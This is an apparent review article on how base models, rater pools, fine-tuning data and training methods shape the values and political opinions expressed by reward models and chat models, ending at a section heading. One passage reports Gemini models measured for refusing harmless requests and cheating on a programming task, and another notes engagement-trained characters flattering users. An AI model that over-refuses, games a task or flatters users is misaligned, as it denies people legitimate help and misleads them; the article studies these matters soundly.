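To check this measure, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, including "obedience" and "duty", and the measure recovered all ten. When they applied it to the ordinary models, "Freedom" scored highest of the roughly 85,000 tokens in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. Because the search covered the whole shared vocabulary and did not favor the psychologists' categories, the contrast between agency and communion seems to be one of the larger differences between the two models' answers to this question.

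### What identical training removed

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings within each pair. One pair used Skywork, a public set of about 77,000 comparisons. Other pairs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in the model's vocabulary.

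In the Skywork pair, the gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stayed about the same. Training moved the two models toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

Each step used 16 comparisons, so the gap stopped narrowing after about 64,000 comparisons, before the models had finished one pass through the dataset. The rest of the training was mostly a second pass through the same comparisons, which did little to close the gap. Adding new comparisons helped more. The final gap was smaller in runs with larger datasets, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice between the two collections of comparisons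 made little difference.

That figure does not apply to other base models. In an exploratory test, the researchers added a reward model based on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba. This model favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, may have widened, and persisted in the run with 106,000 comparisons.

Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. A large dataset therefore does not guarantee convergence, though ordinary training might have closed the gap with the same data.

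The experiments have other limits. The reward models were small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones frozen. Training every parameter might have erased more of what the models inherited. The replies were single words or fragments, and few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Longer replies in the 2025 study followed similar patterns, but Christian and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The training experiments tracked only agency and communion, so other leanings may fade faster or more slowly.

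### Comparisons that say nothing about values

One likely reason a leaning can survive so many comparisons is that most of them have nothing to do with it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward model's score has two parts. One part, $u$, covers qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The other is a weight $k$ multiplied by $v$, which measures how strongly an answer expresses some value, such as independence. The score difference between two answers is then

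$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \big[u(A) - u(B)\big] + k\,\big[v(A) - v(B)\big]$$

If both answers express the value equally, the last term is zero whatever $k$ is. The raters' choice then doesn't change $k$, which stays where the base model left it. If the answers differ on this value in 2% of 100,000 comparisons, only 2,000 comparisons provide evidence about it. A real reward model has no separate parameter for each value, so training on other qualities can still accidentally change how it scores this one.

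In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on policies. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and then on comparisons. During training, they asked the models 550 questions from PRISM on 11 subjects, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

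Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances, often very early in training. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides. Training the smallest Llama model on this dataset raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, hardly changed its neutral share but raised its supportive share by 15 points, although neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions about immigration.

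The researchers then trained the models on two common preference datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI model rated the answers. They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. With DPO on UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 2 points and opposition by 10. One method had a larger effect, raising support for action on climate change by 27 points. But in most pairs in both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in style, tone or length.

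To test whether the data was the cause, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. DPO now changed the stances a great deal. For the smallest Llama model, trained on WildChat, support for immigration rose by 53 points in one version and opposition by 46 points in the other. On abortion, the shifts were 84 and 90 points.

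DPO could therefore change a model's stance when the answers differed in stance, and the standard datasets had little effect because of their content. If a developer kept the same method and raters but showed the raters answers that disagreed about immigration, their feedback could affect the model's position on it. Raters cannot produce this effect when both answers take the same side.

The training method also mattered. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage, changed the same Llama model's stance on immigration by at most 8 points, even with the sharply divided answers. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small change to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. They also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO, which could explain part of the difference between the two methods.

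PPO appears to have worked better on models that started from Alpaca, where it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. But the paper lists the same stance changes for its Llama and Qwen models on every subject in this test, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. If the result is right for either model, PPO's small effect elsewhere depended partly on the starting point. PPO can reward only answers that the policy generates, and a model that nearly always stays neutral generates few opinions to reward.

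### Different models under the same reward

The *Value Drifts* experiments varied the data and the method but did not isolate the effect of the base model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* by training every combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two methods. The base models were chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The datasets were again UltraFeedback and Anthropic's comparisons, and the methods were DPO and PPO.

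The test came from research on politeness. Someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model learns how many stars out of five the expert would give the cake and chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". A mathematical model of polite speech treats each option as having a total value of

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

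The three terms stand for being informative, making the baker feel good and appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights ($\omega$) that best explained each model's choices at intervals during training.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback led to more weight on information, and Anthropic's comparisons led to more weight on kindness. But with both methods and both datasets, the Qwen models gave information more weight than the Llama models did, and the difference persisted.

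The PPO runs help separate the effects of the three models that a developer can hold constant. All the runs used the same finished reward model, so the remaining differences between Qwen and Llama must have come from the policies' starting points and the reference models in the KL penalty. Building the reward model on a different base would not have removed these differences.

The shared reward model may also have brought the policies closer together in one respect. The balance of honesty and kindness that they tried to project ended at about the same value in all four PPO runs. Under DPO, which uses no separate reward model, Qwen's balance tilted almost entirely toward honesty. Murthy and colleagues tested only a narrow kind of conversation. They also ran each method for only one pass through the data, so longer training might have reduced the other differences too.

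### Political leanings after training on facts

An inherited leaning should be easiest to notice when the training data is unrelated to it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) may have found an example in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by AI models. The base models were three sizes of Pythia, an open family whose pretraining data is public.

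The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, left-leaning statements received higher scores on average. The gap was usually larger in larger models. It also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on labor unions and renewable energy, and right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

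Political content in the datasets could not explain much of this. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and the researchers removed it before training. They also trained a simple model that could learn only short word patterns, to check whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared stylistic habits, such as using "not" more often. This model reproduced the leaning on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets.

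Fulay and colleagues did not settle what caused the political leaning, but they suggested that models may learn during pretraining how politicized certain topics are. The findings of Christian and colleagues make that explanation more plausible without confirming it. All the Pythia models learned from the same kind of text, so the experiment could not show whether a different base would have produced a different leaning. Training on facts could also have created the leaning. If true statements about the climate resemble left-leaning ones, a reward model may score both highly even if its base model had no political leaning.

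When a reward model disagrees with its raters, the disagreement may come from noisy labels rather than from the base model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that a small reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. An AI grader often disagreed with the raters about the same pairs, and the researchers trace part of the problem to ambiguous or noisy judgments. To show that a leaning comes from the base model, researchers need to change the base model and keep the comparisons the same.

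### Whether large laboratories can train it away

Large AI companies can collect far more than 100,000 comparisons, so they might be able to erase whatever their reward models inherit. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba trained preference models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Alibaba then trained the model further on ordinary preference data and used it in its internal RLHF system, where it raised scores on the company's own tests by 4% to 8%.

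With more data, the models became better at noticing errors and irrelevant answers, and the larger ones also became better at recognizing correct answers in areas like math and coding. Neither more data nor larger models clearly improved results on tests of subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that those tests reward a particular style, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style. These results suggest that more data doesn't improve every kind of judgment equally, but they don't show whether the base model's leanings survived, because every model in the experiment started from Qwen2.5.

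Reward training may also have to erase greater inherited differences when the base model is larger. Christian and colleagues compared Llama chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma chat models of 2 to 27 billion, and the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with size. The comparison covered only two words and one question, and the researchers did not train reward models from the largest versions. Still, the result counts against the idea that such differences disappear as models get larger.

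Some evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), which compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two sets of models were very similar in how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, cheated on a programming task and made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas.

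For Gemini, the later stages of training did little to change these behaviors, although Google had enough resources to collect any feedback it wanted. The report is informal, and Google DeepMind warns against extending the finding to other companies' models. It also covers policies, not reward models. Later training may have changed little because the supervised examples had already taught the behavior Google wanted. However, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same team, reports that filtering these examples to remove an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

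A large laboratory can change the pretraining, which developers of small open reward models usually cannot do. This would give the laboratory, but not the raters, more control over what its reward models inherit.

Researchers could test directly whether large datasets erase what a reward model inherits from its base model by training reward models from two different large base models on the same millions of comparisons and seeing where they still disagree. No leading company appears to have published such a test. Until someone does, the claim that large datasets erase the inheritance is plausible for values on which the compared responses often differ, but unsupported for other values.

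A developer could also use such a test to improve its data by showing raters the answers that the two reward models rank differently, because the base models probably influenced at least one of the rankings. But the method would miss any bias that both base models share. A possible example comes from the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, in which most of the ten reward models, whether built on Llama or Gemma, gave higher scores to more common words.

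## Whose opinions models express after feedback training

Researchers can also start from a finished model, give it questions that pollsters have already asked the public, find the groups whose answers it most resembles, and look for an explanation in how the developer trained it. In the best-known study of this kind, OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled liberal, educated and well-off Americans, and the researchers noticed a likeness to the contractors OpenAI had hired. The evidence that the raters passed on their politics is weaker than it looks, partly because of how the surveys score models and partly because other training choices could have had the same effect.

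### How OpinionQA compares a model with a group

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, along with answers from thousands of people in 60 demographic groups. The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

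A person picks one option, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on and rescaled them to add up to one. They could then compare a model's probabilities with the share of a group that chose each option. Their similarity score is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\, D_G(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

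where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ the model's distribution of answers to question $q$, $D_G(q)$ the group's distribution, and $N_q$ the number of options. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. Dividing by $N_q - 1$, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

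Suppose 40% of a group answer a question with "a great deal", 30% with "a fair amount", 20% with "not too much" and 10% with "not at all", while a model gives these options probabilities of 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%. Moving 0.3 of the model's probability from "a fair amount" to "a great deal" makes the two distributions equal, so the distance is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90. If the model had put that extra 0.3 on "not at all" instead, the 0.3 would have to move three steps, so the distance would be 0.9 and the score 0.70.

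The score also depends on how certain the model is. A model that always gives this group's most popular answer, "a great deal", scores 0.67. A model that gives each option a 25% probability scores 0.83, so random guessing counts as more similar to the group.

### From davinci to text-davinci-003

The clearest contrast was between davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

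| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model was less similar than davinci to every group in the table, including liberals and high earners, but similarity fell more for conservatives and people on low incomes. On a four-option question, a fall of 0.111 means that the answers are, on average, another third of a step apart.

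Davinci's score fell with each step up through five income brackets, while text-davinci-003's rose with each step. The order of the political groups changed less. Moderates scored highest with davinci and liberals with text-davinci-003, and liberals' lead over very conservative people grew from 0.002 to 0.060.

Text-davinci-003 was also far more certain than people are. On most questions it gave one option a probability above 99%, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Strong optimization can have this effect even when raters are divided, as the earlier example of a 62% majority showed. To account for this, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each political group's answers toward the group's most common choice, then compared them with the model's answers on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003 closely matched the exaggerated views of liberals and moderates, but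 the match varied by subject, and on religion the model was closest to conservatives.

Telling a model which group to imitate helped only a little. In a test with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, most models' answers moved closer to those of the group they were imitating, but the models still imitated some groups better than others.

Training on human feedback doesn't always have this result. AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, was still closest to moderates and to people earning under $30,000, as the base models were. Its score was 0.012 lower than the earlier j1-grande's for the lowest income group, 0.004 lower for the highest, and 0.002 higher for liberals. AI21 disclosed little about its training, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction training.

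The OpenAI comparison has a similar weakness, because some of the difference from davinci may have come from pretraining. OpenAI's index of models for researchers described text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which the company had built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model than davinci.

### The match with OpenAI's contractors

The tuned OpenAI models expressed opinions closest to those of Americans who were liberal, well educated, well off, and either not religious or of a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this fits the InstructGPT contractors, most of whom were young and college-educated. The models matched people over 65 poorly, and that group was almost absent from the contractor pool.

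OpenAI's contractors resembled the groups that the models matched best in education, but most other traits are hard to compare because OpenAI's survey of the contractors did not ask about politics, income or religion. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up much of the pool, and few freelancers in either country are likely to earn $100,000 a year. Most Bangladeshis are Muslim, yet Muslims were not among the groups that the models matched best.

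The absence of older raters cannot be the main reason the models scored low on matching the opinions of people over 65, because the base models, whose answers no rater had judged, also matched this group poorly. Older raters might still have narrowed the gap.

Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI never published who judged answers for its commercial models or what data it used, so their survey results cannot be taken as the raters' opinions. They do not claim that the raters caused the shift. The contractors in the InstructGPT paper may not be the people whose choices trained text-davinci-003.

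### Opinions across countries

OpinionQA covers only Americans. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs around the world. They put these questions to an Anthropic model trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which also compares two distributions but ignores the order of the options.

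The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even so, its answers could be far from all of theirs. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Durmus and colleagues compared models with different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, even though most of the people who provided Anthropic's human feedback were North American. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures. If it is right, the resemblance to Western countries came mostly from something other than the amount of feedback, possibly the largely English pretraining text.

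When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave a stereotyped answer, calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, although only about 31% of Russians do. Asking it questions in Russian did not bring its answers closest to Russian opinion either. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that translation worked better, moving answers toward those of the language's speakers in over 82% of 240 tests. Without translation, the answers of the eight models in the study were again closest to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and far from opinion in Myanmar and Egypt.

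In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared four tuned chat models with the base models they were built on, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in each of seven countries.

Tuning moved the models toward American opinion and away from opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2 was 0.3 percentage points more similar to Americans than to Jordanians before tuning, and Meta's chat version was 4.5 points more similar. The gap between Americans and Chinese grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points more similar to Nigerians than to Americans before tuning, but 3.5 points more similar to Americans afterward. The models' similarity to Germans and Australians hardly changed relative to their similarity to Americans.

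For three of the four chat models, GPT-4 judged the answers in the preference stage, and no human rater took part. A model can therefore shift toward American opinion without any new human judgments. The preferences of OpenAI's raters could still have reached other companies' models indirectly in two ways. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback, and developers took some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning from users' conversations with ChatGPT.

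### Scoring reward models directly

If raters' opinions reach the policy through a reward model, they should be visible in the reward model's scores. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model behind Starling, one of the four chat models, with 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They used the reward model to score each of 181 countries as the answer, then ranked the countries by score. The United States ranked above 99.4% of the others. Among the 21 countries in two Gallup polls of Americans, the reward model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' 2017 ranking and at 0.85 with their 2023 ranking.

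The chat model's ranking of countries was close to those of other models built on Mistral and had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts seldom asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model scored few answers that could pass its preferences on to the chat model.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) ran OpinionQA questions through seven open reward models, including Starling's, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. Yang converted the scores for each question's options into probabilities using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that handles more than two answers. The reward models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education, and they also matched those of people earning under $30,000 well. This pattern is nearly the opposite of text-davinci-003's and much more like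 that of the base models in OpinionQA.

The seven reward models also ranked the groups in similar orders. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 overall and 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.42 for education. The developers had used different preference data, so the rankings should have differed more if each model reflected only its own raters' opinions. A shared influence, possibly the survey method, is a more likely explanation.

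### When random answers look like agreement

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex and health insurance. The models strongly tended to pick the option labeled A, whatever answer it labeled. When the researchers averaged the answers over different orders of the options, the base models gave every option about the same probability. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to random guessing than to the American population's answers.

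A model that guesses at random will seem most similar to groups whose answers are evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census questions and in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Among the income and political groups in OpinionQA, low earners and moderates had the most evenly spread answers, and davinci matched these groups best. People over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and the models matched them poorly.

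Differences in spread could even reverse the order of two groups. Suppose a second group answers the earlier question almost the same way as the first, with 45% choosing "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 15% "not too much" and 10% "not at all".

| | Model that guesses at random | Model that always answers "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| First group (40, 30, 20, 10) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Second group (45, 30, 15, 10) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

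When the model goes from guessing to certainty, both scores fall and the second group overtakes the first. The income groups in OpinionQA followed the same pattern. Yet the two groups in the example share a favorite answer, and the model has not adopted anything distinctive about the second group. Greater certainty alone could therefore have caused the reversal by income, but nobody seems to have checked how much of the reversal it explains.

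Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the reported shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups could be an artifact of such biases. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with other prompts and option orders, and their results held. Reordering the options corrects for a preference for the letter A but not for the effect of certainty. The political result is better supported than the income result, because the comparison with exaggerated group opinions accounted for certainty and text-davinci-003 still matched liberals.

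The same problem may explain what Yang found. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the formula turns those scores into nearly equal probabilities, and the model will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes in conversation. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and offers no neutral option. When not told to choose an option, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer. The researchers read 100 invalid answers from ten models and found that 63% presented arguments for both sides. The models' positions also changed when the researchers asked for open-ended responses.

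Small changes in wording also affected the results. Across ten versions of the same request, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's chart. But GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model stayed in the chart's left-libertarian quarter under every wording. The quiz measured the direction of a model's leaning more reliably than its size. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people are likely to use them and limiting any conclusions to that use.

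### Models released in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have partly followed that advice, and they still find that most models lean toward the American left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through extended role-play in 20 scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not statistically different from zero.

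*Whose Side Are You On?* (November 2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts. Most models supported posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. This may be partly because the Democrats were in opposition, since models also tended to side with the opposition in Russia. GPT-5.6 supported 42% of the Russian opposition's posts and 4% of the ruling party's. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models wrote at length about debated issues and were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

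The left lean is less uniform outside the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined models from six developers on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Grok opposed a third legal gender, while the other five supported it on average. But those five also leaned toward two conservative positions, a ban on burqas in public and immediate deportation for minor offenses, and Grok favored both more strongly.

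Newer models' answers also remain less varied than people's. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey participants from 12 countries and had them answer six questions as those people would. The standard deviation of the answers was 60% of the human figure for Claude Opus 4, 65% for GPT-5.4-mini and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played Americans and gave the same answer 97% to 100% of the time on three of five Pew questions. In that study's main survey, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for the older GPT-4.1-mini.

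Older people may now be less of an exception. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had five models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2, write out percentages for OpinionQA's answer options. The average similarity was 82.7% for people over 65 and 85.1% for those under 30. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 92.1% and 92.5%. The method differs too much from the one used in 2023 to show that the gap has narrowed.

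The leftward lean and the lack of variety therefore persist in the models of 2025 and 2026, though Grok does not lean left. None of these newer studies repeats the test by income. They also cannot show whether feedback training changed the opinions that the leading commercial models express, because the companies do not release the base models for comparison.

### Four possible causes of the same shift

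A chat model may appear more liberal than its base model for several reasons. Its raters may have been liberal and rewarded answers they agreed with. The labeling instructions may have told raters to avoid offending anyone, which could favor liberal answers even if conservatives applied the rule. The example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, before raters compared any outputs, may have leaned left. Or the base model may already have had the same leaning but shown it less clearly, because it was continuing text rather than answering questions.

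These causes also overlap. OpenAI's contractors both wrote example answers for InstructGPT and ranked outputs, so their views could have influenced the model at either stage.

Ziaei narrowed the possibilities by testing Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, after each stage of training. The base model's answers varied more than people's, with 1.22 times the human standard deviation. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 0.59, and preference training raised it only to 0.64. For this model, the loss of variety came almost entirely from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, though the strong optimization used to train text-davinci-003 may have made that model more certain.

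Ryan and colleagues saw a similar division in a test of language comprehension, in which models guessed a secret word from a transcript of two people playing a game. Supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed accuracy much less. This shows that example answers can favor one population before preference training begins, although the test did not measure opinions.

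The base model is also a plausible source of the political lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used AI classifiers to sort samples of the training text for three open models. Most documents were not political, but among those that were, the pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Later training data was available only for OLMo 3, where the ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way on policy as its tuned versions, though its answers were less consistent.

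Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. This correlation cannot show which training stage produced the models' positions, because the datasets are too similar. The positions in the different pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's answers would match almost any of them. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish cause, and they did not test for it by retraining a model on different text.

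Comparing stages also fails to separate the effect of the raters from that of the instructions, since both act through the same judgments. To separate all four causes, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Closest existing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | Who judges the answers | Answers, instructions, example answers, base model | Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings of answers about gender |
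| Labeling instructions | The rule or question | Everything else, with raters assigned to a rule at random | Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question, but trained classifiers instead of chat models |
| Example answers | The supervised fine-tuning data | Base model and later training | Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on two sets of examples |
| Base model | The pretrained network | All examples and judgments | Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons |

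Only the experiment on example answers measured political positions in chat models, and Bhatia and colleagues could trace those positions to the data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, which matches the shift each dataset produced. No comparable result links the politics of a rater pool to that of a finished model. Such a link is plausible, but the similarity between text-davinci-003 and OpenAI's contractors is weak evidence for it.

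An experiment with two versions of each of the four choices would mean training 16 models, which is feasible with small open base models. If every rater judged answers from the same fixed collection, the researchers would need only four sets of human judgments, one for each combination of pool and instructions. They could compare the models' open-ended writing as well as their survey answers, and report how varied the answers were separately from which way they leaned.

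## Meta's fifteen rounds of training on user conversations

Commercial developers rarely publish enough to show what they changed between versions of a model. Meta has come closer than most with the models behind AI Studio, which let people create chatbot characters, such as a cooking teacher or a stand-in for an Instagram celebrity, and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions dated between March 2024 and March 2025. Seven came before Meta opened AI Studio to the American public in July 2024, and the other eight followed at intervals of roughly three to six weeks.

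### One round from start to finish

Each round begins with users' conversations with the current version of the model. Meta filters them for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. At least 10% of the resulting sample must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3%. Meta also balances the sample across languages, regions and users' apparent purposes.

Trained raters then judge replies in two settings. In static chats, they read an existing conversation and compare possible replies to the last message. In interactive chats, they talk to the character and compare two replies at each turn. In both settings, they choose the more engaging reply. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies.

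The paper gives few details about these raters. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that Meta hires contract workers through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier to review conversations with its chatbots. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) connects Alignerr with chatbots built in AI Studio. Some of these workers may have supplied the comparisons, but neither article mentions CharacterFlywheel.

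Meta uses the comparisons to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, one of its open models. The reward model's input includes the character's description and the conversation so far, along with the reply. Meta then trains a new chat model, also starting from Llama 3.1 70B. It first trains the chat model to imitate high-scoring replies that a pool of Meta's models wrote to recent user messages. It then applies a small amount of DPO to make urgent fixes to safety and style, and then uses reinforcement learning against the reward model.

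The last step is an A/B test in which Meta randomly gives the new model to some users and the current one to others, typically 10% of traffic each. It compares the groups' "breadth" and "depth" over seven days. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement, apparently counted in messages sent, among users who engage at least once. Depth can mislead on its own, because a model that drove away its least active users could raise the average for those who remained.

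### What changed and what stayed the same

| Part of the system | Between versions | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations | New each round | Users, within Meta's sampling rules |
| Replies that raters compared | New each round | The latest chat models |
| Extra questions for raters | Revised from time to time | Meta, after seeing failures or adding features |
| Reference model for the KL penalty | A moving average of the policy's checkpoints | Training itself |
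| Rater pool | Not reported | Meta and its suppliers |
| Labeling guidelines | Largely constant | Meta |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta |
| Goal | Engagement | Meta |

Nie and colleagues describe keeping the guidelines largely constant as a "deliberate decision". They wanted comparisons from different months to fit together in one training set, so they changed them only when the product required it. This kept the reward model from mixing two standards, but it also meant that a mistaken rule would last longer.

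The base model may have been less constant at the start than the paper suggests. Meta did not publish Llama 3.1 until July 2024, so the versions from March to early July must have used an unreleased copy or a different model. Each version after that started from Llama 3.1 and also trained on some of the example answers and preference comparisons that Meta had used to turn that model into a general assistant, so the training data still included judgments people had made for another product.

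Meta later replaced the base model with models from outside the training loop. At launch, Meta (2024) described AI Studio as built with Llama 3.1. In August 2026, Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters and began moving existing ones to its latest models.

Users had much less influence on the reward than raters did. Meta trained separate models to predict users' reactions, such as whether someone would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These reactions were poor guides to reply quality. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tend to flatter them and say goodnight, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question that had led to a good answer. Meta ended up using only the predictions of whether a user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used them only to help select replies for the chat model to imitate,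 whereas some developers reward a model directly for users' reactions.

### Reward models tested on later batches

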